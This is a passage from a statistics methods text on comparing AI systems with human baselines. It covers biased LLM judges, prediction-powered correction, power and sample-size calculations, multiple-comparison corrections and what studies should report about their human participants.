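Suppose two systems are equally good, and a judge reproduces the human grades exactly, except that it adds 0.4 points to every answer from the wordier system. If the grades have a standard deviation of 1 point, the intraclass correlation between judge and humans, a measure of agreement that penalises systematic differences, is about 0.96. If the per-question differences between the systems also have a standard deviation of 1, a paired t-test on 50 questions has an expected t of about 0.4/(1/√50) = 2.83. The test would be significant in nearly 80% of such studies even though the systems are equally good, and that percentage would rise with more questions.

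Such a judge could easily pass the alternative annotator test. In the three datasets with 1-to-5 grades that Calderon and colleagues used, human raters differed from one another by 0.51 to 0.84 points on average, more than this judge's bias. The test also pools all items, so it doesn't check whether the judge favours one system.

In Arawjo's simulations of 1-to-5 grades, the false-positive rate peaked when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures, including the intraclass correlation. It returned to 5% only above 0.99. The likely reason is that noise lowers a judge's agreement and also makes its bias harder to detect with a significance test. When agreement is high, there is so little noise that even a small bias becomes significant.

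For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement lowered the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on how biased the simulated judges were. Unbiased judges had the correct false-positive rate at every level of agreement, but a researcher can't tell from agreement alone whether a judge is biased.

Arawjo also found the problem in real data, using 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score of six language models agreed well with two trained raters on 30 random essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters had graded all 860 essays, and their grades showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on average and underrated those on another by 0.06.

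### Correcting the judge with a human-graded sample

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. For a paired comparison, the simplest version is

corrected difference = judge's average difference + average of (human difference − judge's difference)

The first term comes from items that only the judge scored, and the second from items that both the judge and people scored. Suppose the judge scores system A 0.40 points higher than B on 200 questions. On 30 other randomly chosen questions, A leads by 0.42 in the judge's scores and by 0.05 in the human raters' scores. The correction is 0.05 − 0.42 = −0.37, so the corrected difference is 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03.

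The standard error includes the uncertainty in the correction. If the standard deviation is 1 for the judge's differences and 0.6 for its errors, the standard error is √(1²/200 + 0.6²/30) = 0.13, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.23 to 0.29. The 30 human grades alone would give a standard error of about 0.18, so the judge adds information despite its bias. A newer version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, so that a poor judge has little influence.

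On the essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of human-graded essays, and the corrected test was significant in 5% of the samples.

How much the judge helps depends on its squared correlation with the human grades, ρ². With n human-graded items out of N, the effective number of human grades is

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

With 30 human grades, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, the effective sample size is 47. Unlimited judge scores would raise it only to 50. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2.

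The method requires researchers to choose the human-graded items at random and, in a paired study, to have people grade both sides' answers to the same items. They must also develop the judge on separate data, since a judge adjusted to fit the graded items will seem less biased than it is.

Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human-graded items per condition, and 30 are recommended. With fewer than 15, the estimate of the judge's bias is so uncertain that the corrected result can be worse than one from the human grades alone. If the judge matches the human grades on all 15, the method treats it as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one that the judge grades slightly too high and one slightly too low, and disclosing the addition.

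The correction reduces the number of items people need to grade, but it can't make up for having few raters. It aligns the judge's scores with those of the people who graded the sample. If these were the three mental health experts, the corrected scores would estimate the average of their ratings, and a different panel could give a different answer.

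## Where the cases agree and differ, and how many items a comparison needs

The six cases differ in subject, but a few features of each design determine which test fits and how far the result extends:

| Case | Outcome | Design | Items | People in the baseline | Raters | Test used | Test the design called for | Result extends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer questions | 0 to 3 correct answers per question | Paired | 50 questions | 9 radiologists, in groups of 3 | Blinded evaluators with a guideline-based key | Wilcoxon rank-sum | Paired t-test, with a sign test as a check | Similar questions, but only these radiologists |
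| Research ideas | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Independent | 49 human and 49 AI ideas | 49 writers | 79 | t-tests with three different units, and a mixed-effects model | Welch's t-test by idea, or the mixed-effects model | More ideas from such researchers and from this agent |
| Laboratory novices | Finished or not | Independent | One workflow of 3 tasks | 76 without AI (77 with it) | Staff who didn't know the group | Fisher's exact test | Fisher's or Boschloo's test | Similar novices using the same models |
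| Emergency-room diagnoses | Right or wrong | Paired | 76 patients | 2 doctors | 2 | Mixed-effects logistic regression | Exact McNemar test, or that regression | Similar patients, but only these doctors |
| Management cases | Score from 0 to 100 | Shared cases, separate people | 5 cases | 46 doctors | 2 for o1-preview | Mixed-effects model with the same lead on every case | t-test on the five leads, or a model in which the lead varies | Similar doctors, but only these cases |
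| Replacing annotators | Who agrees better with the other annotators | Paired | 50 to 100 recommended | At least 3 annotators | The same annotators | Paired t-test against a margin | Paired non-inferiority test that stays reliable with many ties | Similar items, but only these annotators |

Most of these studies have a large sample of one kind and a small sample of another. The small sample limits the conclusion, whether it is two doctors in the emergency room, five management cases or nine novices who finished. The study of research ideas is the exception, because each human idea came from a different person.

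The studies differ mainly in what researchers could pair. They could pair questions and patients, but not research projects or randomised novices. The management cases fall in between because the doctors and the model answered the same cases, but 46 doctors can't be matched with one model.

In these cases, using an unsuitable unit of analysis did more harm than using an unsuitable test. The leading model's advantage on the breast-cancer questions is significant before correction whether or not the test is paired, but the human lead on executed research ideas was no longer significant once each idea counted as one observation.

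### The smallest possible p-value

Some studies are too small to give a significant result, whatever the data. With b discordant pairs, the exact McNemar test gives its smallest two-sided p-value, 2/2ᵇ, when all of them favour the same side. With k people per group, Fisher's test gives its smallest two-sided p-value, 2/C(2k, k), when everyone in one group succeeds and nobody in the other does.

| Most extreme result | Two-sided p |
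|---|---|
| 5 of 5 discordant pairs favour one side | 0.0625 |
| 6 of 6 discordant pairs favour one side | 0.031 |
| 3 of 3 succeed against 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 succeed against 0 of 4 | 0.029 |

A paired study therefore needs at least six discordant pairs, and researchers don't know in advance how many they will get. Suppose the two sides disagree on 30% of items on average. A study with 20 items will have five or fewer discordant pairs 42% of the time, which is too few for a significant result however they split.

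The same limit applies to a sign test with people as the unit. With only two doctors, as in the emergency room, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5.

### Items needed for 80% power

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, a stricter standard than reaching significance in the best case. A result is significant when it is about 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that point, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

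For a paired t-test, let d be the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The number of items is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² + 1.96² / 2

The second term allows for having to estimate the standard deviation. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 31.4 + 1.9 = 33.3, so the study needs 34 items. In the earlier ten-question example, the standard deviation was 1.32, so d = 0.5 means a difference of 0.66 points on a 10-point scale. A test with ten items would detect that difference only 29% of the time.

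| True difference (in standard deviations) | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 199 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 10 |

For right-or-wrong outcomes on shared items, the calculation needs the difference between the two success rates, δ, and the share of items that are discordant, ψ:

n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

The first square root comes from the standard error if there is no difference, and the second from the standard error if the difference is δ. If the two scores are 80% and 70% correct and 30% of items are discordant, the sum in brackets is 1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539 = 1.527. Squaring that and dividing by δ² = 0.01 gives about 233 items.

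For two independent groups with success rates p₁ and p₂ and average p̄, the number of items per group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / δ²

Detecting the same gap now takes about 293 items per group, or 586 in all. These formulas assume large-sample tests. The exact tests are more conservative and need roughly 20 more, which comes to about 253 shared items for the exact McNemar test and 313 per group for Fisher's.

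Few comparisons with humans have 233 items. If 30% of items are discordant, 100 shared items give 80% power only for gaps of about 15 points or more, and 50 items only for gaps of about 21 points or more. With 20 items, no gap gives 80% power, because the gap can't exceed the share of discordant items, which here is 30 points.

### How often a person and a model disagree

The required number of items depends heavily on ψ, the share of items that are discordant. For the same 10-point gap, a comparison needs 76 items if 10% are discordant, 155 if 20% are and 296 if 38% are. A share of 38% is expected if the two sides' successes on an item are independent, in which case pairing doesn't improve precision.

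Researchers can take ψ from a pilot or an earlier study, but few studies report it. *Exploring ChatGPT’s Efficacy in Orthopaedic Arthroplasty Questions Compared to Adult Reconstruction Surgeons* reports it for 299 exam-style questions on joint replacement. ChatGPT 4 answered 66.9% correctly, a surgeon in advanced training 84.3% and a senior surgeon 85.3%. Only the surgeon in training was right on 78 questions and only ChatGPT on 26, so 35% were discordant. For the senior surgeon, the counts were 82 and 27, or 36%.

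If the answers had been unrelated, about 38% would have been discordant in each comparison. The correlations between ChatGPT's successes and the surgeons' were only 0.11 and 0.05, well below most of those Yeh measured between language programs. This evidence comes from one exam, an old model and two surgeons, but it suggests that the high agreement rates typical of two models are a poor basis for planning a comparison with humans.

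The study also reports no significant difference between ChatGPT and either surgeon (p = 0.066 and p = 0.399), despite gaps of 17 and 18 points on 299 questions. These p-values match a chi-squared test of association on the paired table, which tests whether ChatGPT tended to be right on the same questions as the surgeon, not whether one was right more often. The exact McNemar test gives p-values below 0.000001 for both comparisons, so the surgeons were clearly better.

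### The cost of pass/fail scoring

The t-test generally needs fewer items than the McNemar test because ratings carry more information than passes and failures. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and two independent groups differ by a small shift. The share of the information that survives a pass mark is

φ² / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the share of answers that pass and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the pass mark. If half of the answers pass, 64% of the information survives, so the study needs 1.6 times as many items. If only 14% pass, 41% survives and the study needs 2.4 times as many.

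Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) provide a real example, though without a human baseline, in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. They gave 70 management-consulting tasks to three AI research agents. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Former consultants graded each report from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and about 15 yes-or-no checks per task tested specific facts and calculations. Grades and checks each made up half of a score from 0 to 100, but a zero on any criterion reduced the whole score to zero. A report was acceptable if it had no zero grades, averaged at least 2.5 and passed at least 80% of its checks.

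| Agent | Mean score | Acceptable reports | Reports with a zero on some criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.4 | 11 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 9 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.5 | 9 of 70 | 29 of 70 |

o3 scored significantly better than Claude (signed-rank test, p = 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction). No pair of agents differed significantly in acceptability (McNemar's test, all p-values above 0.79).

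Lost information is only part of the explanation. Much of Claude's deficit came from reports with a zero, and without the rule that a zero wipes out the score, o3's lead shrinks from 22.9 points to 11.3. A high pass mark puts these reports in the same category as reports that just missed it. The test would have detected the gap if every report without a zero had counted as a pass. o3 would then have passed 63 times and Claude 41 times, giving an exact McNemar p-value of at most 0.0003 however their failures overlap.

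The pass mark should therefore reflect what counts as success in practice, and researchers should choose it before seeing the scores. For a company that wants reports it can use without changes, acceptability is the right outcome, but 70 tasks are too few to compare agents on it. o3 and Claude could have disagreed on at most 20 tasks. Even with 20 disagreements, the difference would be significant only if the split were at least 15 to 5, for example if one agent had 15 acceptable reports and the other had five.

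Researchers can also report both outcomes, using the scores for the main comparison and the pass rate as a description. This keeps the extra statistical power of the scores and still shows readers how often the work was good enough.

### Several comparisons at once

Jiang and colleagues compared nine models with three groups of radiologists, which makes 27 comparisons on the full set of questions. If there were no true differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The tests share data, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5%.

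Three corrections are common. Bonferroni's method holds every p-value to the same strict cut-off. Holm's method uses that cut-off only for the smallest p-value, then divides 0.05 by one fewer for each following p-value and stops at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest p-value that is below its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of comparisons, and accepts it and all smaller ones. With five made-up p-values, the cut-offs are:

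| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Number significant | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods limit the chance of even one false positive. Holm's is never less powerful, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it is simpler. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method suits a search for promising models, but a headline claim that a particular model beat the doctors calls for Bonferroni's or Holm's. Brodeur and colleagues used Holm's method to compare how many of the most dangerous possible diagnoses o1-preview and the physicians had listed, and found no significant difference.

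Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of items a study needs. With Bonferroni's method, a paired t-test that has 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation needs 34 items for one comparison, 45 for three, 58 for ten and 68 for 27. The exact McNemar test would need at least 11 discordant pairs to pass the cut-off for 27 comparisons, even if all of them were in the same direction. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

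Dividing the items into topics makes differences harder to detect, because each comparison has fewer items. ChatGPT-4o led the attending physicians by 0.28 points on all 50 questions (adjusted p = 0.03) and by 0.46 points on the 24 imaging questions (adjusted p = 0.06). Welch's t is about 2.56 in both cases, because halving the number of questions offset the larger lead.

### Exaggerated effects

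Low power also makes significant results misleading. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) imagine that 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A survey of 25 people would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. Under an exact test, a result in B's favour is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) prefer B, so every such result overstates B's popularity. In a survey of 100 people, 61 are enough, and the exaggeration nearly disappears.

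Statisticians call the average exaggeration among significant results a type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. In another example by Card and colleagues, two models agree on 90% of 500 test questions and one is truly 2 points better. McNemar's test has about 25% power to detect this difference, and the average gap among significant results is almost 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the power is nearly 80% and the exaggeration is about 10%.

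A small study that finds a large, barely significant advantage for an AI system has probably overestimated it. The overestimate is likely to be larger if the researchers tried several systems and reported the best one, or if journals and companies publish mainly the significant results. A second study planned around the first one's estimate will then be too small. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

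Researchers sometimes calculate power after a study, using the difference they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this because the result adds no information beyond the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an "observed power" of about 50% in any study.

Their survey of language research from 2019 shows that small designs were already normal then. Among 117 comparisons based on human ratings, 69% used 100 or fewer items, and 57% collected three ratings per item. In their simulations with as much variation as in most of the datasets they examined, three raters and 100 items gave less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale. The systems in the survey are obsolete, and the gap between a current model and people may be larger than the small improvements researchers were looking for then. But low power is still a problem, because many of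 the studies in the cases above have fewer than 100 items.

Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation, which works even when no simple formula exists:

1. Choose the test and the true difference that the study should detect.
2. Generate artificial ratings with realistic variation between items and between raters, including how much raters differ in their preference for one side.
3. Run the test on the artificial data and repeat thousands of times.
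4. Count the share of significant results in the right direction, which is the power, and average their size to see the exaggeration.

Realistic values for the variation are hard to find because few papers publish them, so simulating a range of values is better than relying on one guess.

### Planning by number of sources

All the sample sizes above assume independent items. When several items share a source, such as a patient, document or template, the required number grows by a factor equal to the design effect.

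Suppose a study needs 34 independent items but asks four questions about each patient, and the differences within a patient have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the study needs 34 × 2.5 = 85 questions, or 22 patients. Even with unlimited questions about each patient, it would need about 18 patients. With one question per patient, it would need only 34 questions, but also 34 patients.

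Qiu tested whether researchers can predict this cost before running an evaluation. For school maths problems made from templates, a pilot with 15 source questions gave a correlation of 0.74. The pilot predicted how the standard deviation of a 100-problem score would depend on the number of templates:

| Templates × problems per template | Predicted (points) | Measured (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
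| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

A team that wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points could therefore use 50 templates but not 20. Doubling the number of problems from each of 20 templates would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The correlation can be much weaker. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set. Public results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict this reduction for a typical new system.

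These figures are medians, and individual predictions were off by up to about 16% on the maths problems. The predictions also had to allow for drawing many of the sources from a small pool, and without that adjustment they were off by 13% to 35%.

The method is harder to apply to human comparisons because Qiu studied the scores of single systems. A paired comparison needs the correlation between differences, and estimating that requires people's answers. Qiu also recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, which is most of the 22 patients the example's whole study would need. When no earlier human data exist, the simplest solution is to take one item from each source.

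### What to report about the human baseline

Readers can't judge any of this unless a study describes its human baseline. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for AI developers who test their models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests themselves, and has two levels:

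| Topic | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including the field and experience of any "experts" | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics for human performance | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | How participants were motivated, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems |

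This information has to be in the developer's own report, even if someone else collected the baseline. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why there is none and offer another point of comparison, such as a stronger model's score or thresholds set by experts.

How people are tested can affect a comparison more than sampling error does. *HumanVQA* tested 153 people on 960 questions about images. Their accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat people under the first condition, but only six did under the second. The 14-point gap in human accuracy came entirely from the testing conditions, and it is about the smallest gap that a comparison on 100 shared items can reliably detect.

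The standard calls for a measure of uncertainty but not for a statement of what kind of variation it covers, which makes a comparison harder for readers to check. In one of its model texts, an interval for an AI system comes from ten runs of the same test, so it doesn't show how the system would do on other questions.

The standard also doesn't ask for item-by-item results. Separate intervals for the humans and the model are a poor substitute, because they can overlap even when the difference is significant. In the standard's invented example, experts average 62% (51.7% to 72.3%) and the model 47.3% (42.1% to 52.5%). The intervals overlap slightly, but treating the two averages as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01.

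For right-or-wrong outcomes, four counts are enough: the number of items that both sides got right, that neither got right, that only the AI got right, and that only the humans got right. With these counts for the joint-replacement questions, readers can correct the published test. For ratings, Card and colleagues recommend sharing the anonymised raw data, which would also give later researchers the variances they need to plan their studies.
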